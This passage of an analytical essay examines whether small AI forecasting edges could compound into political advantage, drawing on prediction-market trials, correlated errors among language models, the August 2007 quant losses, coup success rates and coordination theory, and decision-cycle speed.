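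They also let Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi with real money for 26 days in April and May 2026. It turned $200 into $360.67, a gain of 80%, and won 50.9% of the time. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. The trial shows that the rule can make money at real prices after fees, but one small account over less than a month is too little to show that the profit would continue. One of the researchers works for Kalshi's research arm.

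### From $35 to $2 million

Alexander reports a much more dramatic success, for which the only source is the founder of an AI forecasting company. The founder claimed that the company's system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and Alexander believes it.

Small predictive edges can produce large trading gains when bets are repeated many times. Without fees, a bettor who sizes even-money bets by the Kelly criterion and has a 55% chance of winning each one would typically need about 2,200 bets to double their money nearly 16 times. At ten bets a day, that would take about 220 days. With a 60% chance, about 540 bets would be enough.

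Luck could also produce such a result if enough people tried. With fair bets, a person has at most a one in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, however they size their bets, and people who lose their $35 rarely report it. The founder probably had some skill, but this case became known because it succeeded, so it cannot show how much skill the founder had or how often equally skilled people failed.

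### From markets to politics

Trading and politics differ most in the number of bets. The table shows how good a forecaster must be, under Grinold's law, to reach an information ratio of 1.0 and so finish ahead in about 84% of years.

| Independent bets a year | Skill needed | Equivalent hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 60% |
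| 4 | 0.50 | 75% |

A party that fights 100 separate contests a year could do well with the 55% edge in the earlier examples. But a group that faces four decisions in a coup needs far more than a small edge, and Medallion's record gives no reason to think a small one would be enough.

Fast results also help traders find out whether they have an edge. With a hit rate of 50.75%, it takes about 18,000 independent bets for the expected lead of wins over losses to reach twice the typical random swing. A firm that makes 1,000 such bets a day could make that many within a month. A faction that made one contested decision a day would need 49 years, and its members might still disagree about which decisions had turned out well. It could therefore rely on a bad forecasting system for a long time, or abandon a good one after a few unlucky results.

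Traders can limit their loss on any one bet, as the 15% cap in Prediction Arena forced the models to do. LTCM could also divide its capital among many bets, but it collapsed because it borrowed so much. Plotters may be unable to keep their stakes small, and political actors who can may still overcommit as LTCM did, for instance by promising the same few ministries to too many allies.

The limit on size might work differently in politics, which would support the view that small edges compound. A fund that grows too large moves prices against itself, and its profits give it no authority over the exchange. A party that wins an election, however, can appoint judges and rewrite electoral rules, which may make its next victory easier. Markets therefore provide little evidence about this kind of reinforcement, which could make a political lead permanent.

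Successful politicians, like successful traders, are a selected group. A leader who guessed correctly at three turning points may look like a master strategist, but one in eight people would guess all three correctly by tossing a coin. Researchers can publish the results of every trading account in an experiment, but many failed plots leave no record.

A faction could also avoid some of these difficulties by using its edge in markets and spending the profits on politics. Mercer, for example, became a prominent backer of Donald Trump. Money can pay for campaigns and organisers, but rivals can raise it in other ways. A fund whose profits stop compounding at a certain size gives its owners a large income, but others can still compete with them.

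## What happens when many decisions rely on one model

As Grinold's law implies, a small edge adds up over many decisions only if the mistakes are largely unrelated. A faction that asks one AI system about everything may repeat the same mistake in dozens of decisions.

### The effective number of decisions

Suppose a faction makes *N* decisions, and the average correlation between the errors in any two of them is *r*. If *r* is 0, a mistake in one decision does not help predict a mistake in another. If *r* is 1, the faction gets all of them right or all of them wrong.

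With independent errors, the variance of the total result (the square of its typical random swing) is *N* times the variance of one decision. Correlation adds something for every pair of decisions, so the variance becomes *N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) times that of one decision. The faction's expected lead is the same as before, but luck matters more. The whole set is worth only

effective number of decisions = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

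*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this correction to 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish. The table applies it to 100 decisions, each with a 55% chance of success.

| Correlation of errors | Effective number of decisions | Limit, however many decisions | Chance of winning most of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none | 84% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 76% |
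| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 | 57% |

(The last column counts a tie as half a win and assumes that the shared errors roughly follow a bell curve.)

The effective number of decisions cannot exceed 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 decisions to a million adds less than one effective decision.

Correlated errors make extreme results much more likely, though the average is still 55 wins out of 100. With independent errors, the faction has about one chance in 500 of winning 70 or more, and about the same chance of winning 40 or fewer. With a correlation of 0.1, each chance rises to about one in five. A faction that needed at least 70 wins might therefore prefer correlated errors, if it could survive the equally likely result of 40 or fewer.

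Correlation also limits how much a faction can safely stake. Suppose it has five disputes running at once, each with a 55% chance of success, and stakes the usual Kelly amount of 10% of its resources on each. If the correlation between outcomes is 0.3, the best stake is only about 4.5% on each. By staking 2.2 times that amount, the faction will slowly lose resources, even though the odds favour it in every dispute.

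### Why one model's mistakes go together

A mistaken model of a rival can affect every decision that involves that rival. Suppose faction A relies on a model in which B's leader backs down under pressure. The model has a 60% chance of being right. If it is right, A wins 65% of its decisions, and if it is wrong, A wins only 40%. On average A still wins 55%, but its chance of winning most of 100 decisions is about 61%, and further decisions will not raise it, even though the correlation between the outcomes of any two decisions is only about 0.06.

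Training data can have a similar effect. A model that learned about armies mainly from countries where officers obey civilians may overestimate loyalty in every garrison it assesses. Current sources, such as the distorted reports that officials send to autocrats, can also have this effect. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran dozens of its own bots with the same instructions, and the best twelve all got their news from one service, AskNews. If AskNews missed a story, all twelve could miss it.

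Models can also copy the same forecast. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Two models that follow the market this closely provide hardly any more information than one.

### How often different models make the same mistake

A faction could consult a second model, but that helps only if the second model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

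Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. Accurate models also tended to share errors even when they came from different companies. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

*Three Ceilings* (2026) suggests how this could happen. Companies train their models on much of the same text, use similar methods to shape their behaviour, and sometimes train one model on another's answers. The paper assumes that progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, while the shared part of its errors rises from half to four-fifths. Its individual errors fall from 10% to 2%, but its shared errors only from 10% to 8%. A second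 model therefore catches far fewer of the improved model's mistakes.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

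The figure of 0.77 may exaggerate how often the models make the same mistakes. If two perfect forecasters both give an event its true chance of 60%, they miss the outcome by the same amount every time, even though neither is mistaken. But *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compared the models' forecasts on Metaculus questions, rather than their errors, and also found that the strongest general models made very similar predictions. Grok 4 and a model trained specifically for forecasting differed more from the rest.

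These studies compare different models on the same questions. They do not measure how one model's mistakes are correlated across different questions, which determines a faction's effective number of decisions.

### Why larger teams of models can do worse

In summer 2026, a team of the ten best Metaculus bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08, according to Wilson. The larger team's score is roughly equivalent to giving the right answer a 53% probability when the professionals give it 60%.

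Correlated errors cannot fully explain why larger teams did worse. If all the bots were equally good, correlation would stop a larger team from improving, but it would not make the team worse. The spring results suggest that weaker bots were the main cause. The best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored about −2, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse.

Many of the weaker bots were probably wrong in the same direction. If their errors had been unrelated and equally likely to be too high or too low, they would have mostly cancelled out in a team of 274, but they didn't. The scores alone aren't enough to determine how strongly the errors were correlated.

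*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a test of 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one was right. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to correlated errors, though weaker models may also have outvoted better ones.

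### Algorithmic monoculture

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can make their decisions worse on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60%. Under one of the paper's ranking models, the average results are as follows.

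| Method | Value of first hire | Value of second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses its own ranking | 1.43 | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 1.47 | 1.00 | 2.47 |

When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list. With a separate ranking, it would reassess the remaining candidates, including any good one the first firm had underrated. Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

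The loss is small here, and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. Under another common ranking model, there is no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

A single faction can face the same problem when it fills several posts. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a committee hiring two people. Under many conditions, it should hire its first choice, then rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day. A faction that takes its ten new officials from one model's list uses the same ranking for every post.

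### August 2007

In August 2007, investment funds that used similar computer models lost money at the same time, even though each had spread its investments across hundreds of companies. They bought some shares and bet against others so that a general rise or fall in the market would hardly affect them.

Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and bet against those that had done best. In 2006, its daily return typically varied by about 0.5 percentage points.

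| Date in August 2007 | Return of the simulated strategy |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 7th | −1.16% |
| Wednesday 8th | −2.83% |
| Thursday 9th | −2.86% |
| Friday 10th | +5.92% |

Many real funds had borrowed to make larger bets. A fund with $4 of such bets for every $1 of capital would have lost over a quarter of its capital in the first three days. According to press reports at the time, some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. One of Renaissance's funds was down 8.7%.

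Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund suddenly sold its holdings, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. The sale moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds then cut their own positions, which made the losses worse, and so they missed part of Friday's recovery.

Khandani and Lo (2011) later used transaction data and simulations to trace the selling back to July. They identified a 45-minute burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. From 8 August, the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew from the market.

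The funds could have lost money this way even if their forecasts were sound. Khandani and Lo imagine funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and bet against every share with an even one. If enough funds did this and one had to sell quickly, the rest would lose money, even though the rule has no predictive value.

Competition had also made the funds more fragile. The simulated strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, so funds needed to borrow more to earn the same profit.

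Several parties using similar models could likewise abandon the same ally at once, with each departure making the ally a worse partner for the rest. The damage could last longer than it did in the stock market, where prices largely recovered by Friday, because an abandoned ally may not come back.

### Using several advisers

A faction can reduce these risks by dividing its decisions among several models, for example by giving 25 of its 100 decisions to each of four models. The benefit depends on how similar the models' errors are and how good the extra models are.

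| Advisers | Effective number of decisions | Chance of winning most, at 55% per decision | The same, at 53% per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 3.3 | 57% | 54% |
| Four models, correlation of 0.2 between them | 4.3 | 58% | 55% |
| Four models with unrelated errors | 12.2 | 64% | 58% |

If adding models lowers a faction's average success rate from 55% to 53%, dividing decisions among them helps only if the models make very different errors. A faction with sole access to an unusually good system would therefore gain little by giving some of its decisions to ordinary ones.

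The faction could also ask several models about each decision. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that choosing the most accurate models is best when their errors are independent, but not necessarily when the errors are correlated. The maker of one bot in the Metaculus spring tournament included Grok because its forecasts differed from the other models', and the bot came eleventh out of 173.

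People may be a better source of different opinions. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a method in which a person and an AI system decide separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. On six datasets, including two on geopolitical forecasting, the method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three people and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements. It works best when the person and the system are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. If the system is much better than the people, following the system alone is more accurate.

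Testing the model may help more, because a shared mistake produces a run of failures that A can notice. In the earlier example, A's model was either right about B's leader, and A won 65% of its decisions, or wrong, and A won 40%. Suppose A holds back 80 decisions until it knows the results of the first 20, and stops using the model if it has won ten or fewer. A would then drop a wrong model 87% of the time and a right one 12% of the time. Even if A has no edge without the model, its chance of winning most of the 100 decisions rises from 61% to about 67%.

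Using a second model to check the first is less reliable. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A good test result also would not protect the faction if a rival later fed the model false information.

### What independence costs

A president who is weakening the courts over several years may be able to wait for 20 results, but officers who have one weekend cannot. An independent human judgement also takes time, because the person has to study the question before seeing the model's answer.

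Each extra adviser also makes a secret harder to keep. A faction that asks three AI companies whether a certain brigade would obey an order reveals its interest in that brigade to all three. It could run the models on its own computers, but only if the models' owners allow it. Consulting more officers is even riskier, since any of them might warn the government.

The most private option is to ask the same model again, starting from a different assumption, such as that B's leader will fight. Research on people suggests that this helps more than simply asking the same person twice, but less than asking different people. If the model was never given reports of how B's leader behaves under pressure, asking it again will not provide that information.

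## Coups as coordination games

In a military coup, most officers want to end up on the side that the others choose, so their choices are correlated. The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of coups on this idea in *Seizing Power* (2014). If the theory is right, a small change in what officers expect of one another can decide who governs, so a single well-timed forecast might be enough to win.

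### Battles, elections and coordination games

In a coordination game, each participant wants to do what most others will do. Drivers play one when they choose which side of the road to use. Officers also play one during a coup, because those who back the losing side may go to prison or die.

Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants, many of them in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they supported. They backed the likely winner, partly out of self-interest and partly to protect their soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that officers did not want to sacrifice their men to a lost cause or fire on fellow soldiers, which helps explain why most coups involve little bloodshed.

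Singh argues that both sides in a coup hope to rule the country afterwards, so they avoid a destructive civil war, and the side that seems to be losing usually surrenders or flees. He is objecting to an older view, best known from Edward Luttwak's book *Coup d'État*, that a coup is a battle which the stronger or more skilful side should win.

Another account treats a coup as a kind of election, in which the side with more support wins. The reviewer in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* once reasoned similarly. After a coup attempt failed in Lesotho, the reviewer predicted that another was unlikely, largely because opinion polls showed that most citizens rejected military rule. Singh replied with the example of Mali, and the reviewer conceded that earlier polls were a poor guide to whether people would support a later coup.

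If coups are battles, forecasters should compare the two sides' forces, and if coups are elections, they should find out whom people prefer. If coups are coordination games, forecasters need to know what officers believe about one another, which is harder to observe than troops or opinions.

### How often coups succeed

About half of all coup attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne published the most widely used list of attempts in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and have kept it up to date. They count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (2021), Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz compared this list with Singh's and with their own, which requires ten days in power.

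| Data | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Powell and Thyne, 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Albrecht and colleagues, 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| – led by elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76% |
| – led by other officers | 286 | 83 | 29% |

Singh divides coup attempts into those by generals, by middle-ranking officers who command fighting units, and by junior officers and enlisted men. He finds a strong correlation between the plotters' rank and their success. The percentages in the last two rows come from outside Singh's work and group coups by the plotters' political position instead of their rank. Albrecht and colleagues count Colonel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt as the work of outsiders, but his 1954 coup as an elite one, because by then he belonged to the ruling junta.

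Singh attributes the pattern to how much influence a coup's leaders have over other officers' expectations. Other officers are likely to believe a general who says the army has changed sides, whereas a captain has to persuade them that anyone senior agrees.

Knowing the plotters' position helps a forecaster a lot. Someone who gave every attempt in Albrecht and colleagues' data a 48% chance of success would have a Brier score of about 0.25. Giving elite officers 76% and the rest 29% would improve it to about 0.20. That gain is more than twice the edge that the best forecasters seemed to have over market prices. But both sides usually find out quickly who is leading a coup, so neither gains an edge from knowing it.

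The overall success rate also reflects when plotters choose to act. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the success rate measures how they weigh risk against reward. If they would lose as much from failure as they would gain from success, they should act when their chance reaches 50%. About half of their attempts would then succeed if their forecasts were calibrated, even if otherwise crude. Better forecasters might find more opportunities or avoid more hopeless attempts, but their success rate could stay the same. On this reasoning, generals may succeed more often partly because they have more to lose and wait for better odds.

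### Focal points

When several outcomes are possible, people may settle on the one they expect one another to expect. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a focal point. In one of his experiments, people had to choose a meeting place on a map without talking to their partners. Seven out of eight chose the bridge, as the blogger Colwell recounts. The bridge could serve as a focal point because it stood out to everyone, even if it was not the best place to meet.

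Two failed coups that Orbach describes show how a person can play a similar part. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers killed several leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. Some senior officers sympathized, and some undecided ones were considering joining. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Because the army treated his word as final, each officer could tell what the others would do.

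In July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power. Both the plotters and their opponents assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. The plot collapsed once people knew he had survived, even though the plotters kept saying that the whole army supported them.

Orbach uses these cases to argue that ideology matters more than Singh allows. This is a good objection, but it fits the coordination theory better than it first appears to, because a shared ideology helps each officer predict how the others will react. It can therefore affect even officers who do not believe in it. A forecaster who understood Japan in 1936 could have predicted that an order from the emperor would settle the matter. Predicting whether he would give one was much harder, since he usually stayed out of government.

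### A small shift in expectations

Suppose a coup succeeds if more than half of the army's officers go along with it. Each officer has a tipping point, the share of the army that must seem likely to go along before that officer will too. The tipping points follow a bell curve with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

If everyone expects 52% of officers to acquiesce, all the officers with tipping points below 52% do so. They make up 54% of officers. The others see this and raise their expectations to 54%, which brings in more officers, and so on.

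| Round | Share acquiescing if all first expect 52% | If all first expect 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 46% |
| 2 | 58% | 42% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 92% | 8% |
| 6 | 98% | 2% |

The officers have the same preferences in both columns, but a four-point difference in what they first expect determines whether nearly all of them acquiesce or hardly any do.

This happens only if most officers are willing to follow the crowd. If the standard deviation were 50 points, about a third of them would choose their side regardless of what the others did. An initial expectation of 52% would then drift back towards 50%, and the army would stay divided.

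Firm loyalties seem to have mattered in one of Singh's own cases. In 1967, plotters in Ghana created enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them, but middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. The Strategy Bridge calls it odd that Singh treats this as support for the coordination theory. Orbach notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, so officers elsewhere may be less willing to follow the majority.

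### What global games add

The model above takes the officers' first expectations as given. Researchers in a branch of game theory called global games try to explain where those expectations come from. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) begins with a two-investor example from earlier work by Carlsson and van Damme.

Each investor can stay out and get nothing. If both invest, each gains *θ*. If only one does, that investor gets *θ* − 1. When *θ* is 0.7, for instance, each gains 0.7 if both invest, but an investor who invests alone loses 0.3. If both know that *θ* is between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are stable outcomes, and we can't predict from theory alone which will happen.

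Now suppose that each investor sees only a slightly inaccurate private estimate of *θ*, and invests if that estimate is above some cutoff. An investor whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks the other investor's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it, so there is a 50% chance that the other will invest. The expected gain from investing is then the estimate minus 0.5. An investor at the cutoff must be indifferent between investing and not investing, so the expected gain there is zero and the cutoff is 0.5. Errors in the estimates, however small, therefore leave only one of the two stable outcomes.

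*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) applies this reasoning to coups. In the simplest version of its model, a regime's strength is the share of potential participants who must join a coup for it to succeed. Let *b* be the gain from joining a successful coup divided by the loss from joining a failed one. When people have almost perfect information, everyone joins if the regime's strength is at or below *b*/(1 + *b*), and nobody joins otherwise.

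If the gain equals the cost, the dividing line is 50%, so a regime with a strength of 49% falls and one with 51% faces no attack. If the gain is three times the cost, the line rises to 75%.

This helps the case for prediction, because a forecaster who knew the regime's strength and the officers' incentives could work out what the officers would do. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments have given only limited support to the theory's predictions. Real officers may not follow such a long chain of reasoning about one another.

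Baker and colleagues also fitted a fuller version of the model to data on coups since 1950 and simulated what would have happened if potential participants had had better information. Of the 398 country-years with a coup attempt, 173 had a successful coup, and the simulated average was almost the same, at 173.4. The number of failures with very broad participation fell from three to about one. By contrast, when they changed a measure associated with weaker regimes, successes rose by about 16%.

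That is some evidence that better information matters less than the balance of strength. But the simulation improved everyone's information at once and held the number of attempts fixed, so it does not show what one faction would gain by being better informed than the rest.

### Public news and past coups

Morris and Shin also explain why public news can have more effect than private news with the same content. An officer who hears privately that a general has changed sides learns only about the general. If the general announces it on television, the officer also knows that every other officer has heard it.

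In the tipping-point example, suppose all the officers first expect 48% to acquiesce. Giving one officer encouraging news in private would change almost nothing, but public news that raised everyone's expectation to 52% would reverse the result.

Protests can work in the same way. According to *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, a large protest gives elites a public sign of how citizens feel, which helps them coordinate against a leader. Elites react more strongly than the information alone would justify because they know their colleagues have seen the protest too.

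*Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others do. Because a failed coup is public, when a regime survives an early attempt, all the officers in the model learn that it is fairly strong. They may then refrain from rebelling however dissatisfied they become, because none of them expects the others to rebel.

Officers' anger matters only if they expect one another to act on it, which makes some apparently useful evidence hard to interpret. A forecaster might learn that officers' pay has fallen and that most of them are angry, but in Little's theory such facts can have an ambiguous effect once a regime has survived its first turmoil.

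### Whether anyone can foresee the turning point

A faction that foresees where expectations will settle can act before the others. In the tipping-point example, 54% of officers acquiesce in the first round and 98% in the sixth. A party leader who recognised the trend in the first round could offer support while it was still valuable, or leave a doomed government in time. By the fourth round, everyone would know who was winning, and the same forecast would be nearly useless.

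The outcome is hardest to predict when a small shift would change it. Suppose faction A can estimate the officers' first expectation with a typical error of 4 percentage points, while faction B's typical error is 5. Each predicts that the coup will succeed if its estimate is above 50% and fail if it is below.

| Distance of first expectation from 50% | Chance that B predicts correctly | Chance that A predicts correctly |
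|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 54% | 55% |
| 2 points | 66% | 69% |
| 5 points | 84% | 89% |
| 10 points | 98% | 99% |
| 20 points | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Faction A's errors are a fifth smaller than faction B's, but this never raises A's chance of being right by much more than five percentage points. The advantage is greatest when the first expectation is about 5 points from the turning point. Both factions are nearly guessing when it is closer, and both can predict the outcome when it is much further away. A coup is a single contest, so the advantage cannot add up over time.

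Influence is more powerful than prediction here. A faction that could shift everyone's expectation by four points would turn a certain failure into a certain success whenever the starting point was between 46% and 50%. Prediction could help the faction judge whether the shift would be enough, but with a typical error of four points, the faction might easily mistake 44% for 48%.

A forecast can also influence the outcome of a coup if officers hear it. If many officers consulted the same AI system and knew their colleagues did too, its answer could become a focal point. The forecast might then come true because officers believed it, which would help a faction that controlled the answer more than one that merely received it a little earlier.

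Forecasters know more about where coups are likely than about how a particular one will unfold. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, Singh found that attempts were more likely in poor countries and those that had already had a successful coup. Those facts are public and change slowly. A coup's timing may depend on a few people's private ambitions, which is why Luttwak, quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), called coups "quite unpredictable."

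### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, announced that they had taken over from President Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the opposition from its parliament building in Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days.

The plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, and according to The Strategy Bridge, all the senior officers supported them. Both the battle account and the plotters' rank therefore suggested that the coup would succeed. Singh chose the case because it seemed unlikely to fit the coordination theory.

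In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, Yeltsin's side won by changing expectations. It persuaded the public, the army and politicians that the plotters were feeble old men without support, and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. Much of this was misinformation, but the plotters themselves began to doubt that their troops would obey. They called off an attack on the parliament building at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

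Whether a slightly better forecast would change an officer's choice of side can depend on what the officer stands to gain or lose. Suppose an officer starts from the 76% success rate of elite coups, and a better adviser lowers the estimate to 71%. An officer who wants to back the likelier winner would still choose the plotters. But one who would lose three times as much by backing a failed coup as they would gain by backing a successful one should join only if the chance of success is above 75%, so the lower estimate would change their decision.

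The plotters had more to gain from foresight than anyone. An accurate forecast that they would come to doubt their own troops might have stopped them from starting the coup. But this would have been a conditional forecast about an event with little precedent, and it would have had to allow for Yeltsin's response. Because the attack never took place, nobody can say even now how accurate a forecast of the troops' obedience would have been.

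Yeltsin's success is better evidence that influence matters than that prediction does. His side needed some sense of what officers would believe, and may have judged this better than the plotters did. But it won by making public claims, and could have done so without forecasting the outcome any better than its opponents. Singh gives a similar explanation for the failure of Hugo Chávez's 1992 coup attempt in Venezuela, which had wide support but a garbled public message, according to The Strategy Bridge.

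One coup is too little evidence to settle the question. It is easy to see afterwards that the plotters' confidence was fragile, but if the coup had succeeded, people would probably have called the same hesitant officials cautious and realistic.

### What defenders gain

A government can use foresight too. If it learns that officers are beginning to expect its fall, it can show publicly that important commanders, parties or courts still support it. In the tipping-point example, a government that lowers expectations by four points cancels a four-point rise achieved by the plotters.

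Defenders may be able to use a forecast sooner than plotters, because they can speak openly while plotters must keep their plans secret. They also benefit if people already accept that an institution has the final word, as the Japanese army did with the emperor in 1936. South Korea's parliament played a similar role in December 2024, when it voted down the president's declaration of martial law within hours.

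During the July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the plotters took over a major television station, but President Erdoğan still reached the country through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that in a modern country, neither side can expect to control what everyone hears. A faction that correctly predicted how officers would react to the first announcement could still be wrong about the result, because it would also have to predict how they would react to the other side's reply.

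## Speed of decision in a crisis

In a coup, each side may have to respond to the other within hours, so a faction that decides quickly might beat one that forecasts slightly better. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described conflict as a loop in which each side repeatedly observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what it means, decides what to do, and acts. One pass through the loop is a decision cycle.

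*Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* describes the usual claim that a side with a faster decision cycle can force its opponent to keep starting again. Suppose faction A completes a cycle in one hour and faction B takes three. At noon, B sees that a garrison is quiet and begins to prepare an order for it. By the time B issues the order at three o'clock, A has acted three times, and the order may no longer fit the situation.

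A small lead in speed has much less effect. If A's cycle takes 55 minutes and B's takes 60, A needs 11 hours to gain one extra move. Speed also can't correct a mistake in the second step, so a faster faction that has misjudged the army will act on that mistake sooner.

Speed can help a faction fit more decisions into the same time or act first on news that everyone has. The first benefit is modest for a faction with a small edge. A faction with a 55% chance of winning each decision has a 63% chance of winning most of 11 decisions. Making 18 decisions in the same time would raise that to only 66%, counting a tie as half a win.

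### Races in financial markets

Acting first can be worth much more than acting second. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When the price of an American share index jumps in Chicago, offers to sell related investments elsewhere become too cheap, and the fastest trading firms notice at almost the same moment. The first order to arrive can buy everything on offer at the old price, leaving nothing for the second.

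The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed that one firm still profits by trading first even if every firm sees the news simultaneously and has identical equipment. A lead of a millionth of a second can therefore be worth as much as a lead of a full second. Faster technology does not remove the reward for being first. A profitable price gap between index futures in Chicago and a matching fund in New York typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit per unit traded hardly changed.

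In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured such races using 43 days of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015. The messages included failed orders, which ordinary trading records leave out, so the researchers could see who lost as well as who won.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
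| Most common winning margin | 5–10 millionths of a second |
| Median winning margin | 46 millionths of a second |
| Average winning margin | 79 millionths of a second |
| Average value of a race | about £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Estimated total value in share markets worldwide | about $5 billion a year |

This is some of the best evidence for the compounding view. A lead far too small for a person to notice can win a whole prize, and many tiny prizes add up to billions of dollars. But even the fastest firms didn't win consistently. In 85% of races, the first loser was one of the six firms that won most often, and it usually lost to another of the six. In about 4% of races, random delays inside the exchange let an order that arrived slightly later win.

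Delays in politics are far less regular than on an exchange. Suppose two factions, A and B, learn that a small party has left the governing coalition, and each rushes to offer it a ministry. A's offer arrives five minutes earlier than B's on average, but the timing of each typically varies by 30 minutes because people are asleep or in meetings. A's offer then arrives first only about 55% of the time. The party's leader can also hear both offers before choosing, whereas an exchange has to accept the first valid order.

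Rules can remove almost all the advantage of being slightly faster. Budish and co-authors propose that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as one second, then process them together in an auction. Scheduled votes have a similar effect in politics because the party that decides first still has to wait for the vote.

### Why instant thinking does not make instant decisions

Suppose a faction's decision cycle takes ten hours. The faction spends four hours working out what the news means and choosing a response, then six reaching people, persuading them and getting them into place. If AI makes the thinking instant, the cycle still takes six hours, so it is only about 1.67 times as fast.

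| Share of the cycle spent thinking | Cycle speed if thinking is ten times as fast | Cycle speed if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 times | 1.25 times |
| 40% | 1.56 times | 1.67 times |
| 60% | 2.17 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

The difference between two factions that both have AI is smaller still. If people spend 4 hours of a 10-hour decision cycle thinking, a faction with instant AI advice needs 6 hours, and a rival whose AI thinks ten times as fast as people needs 6.4. The faction with instant advice is about 7% faster.

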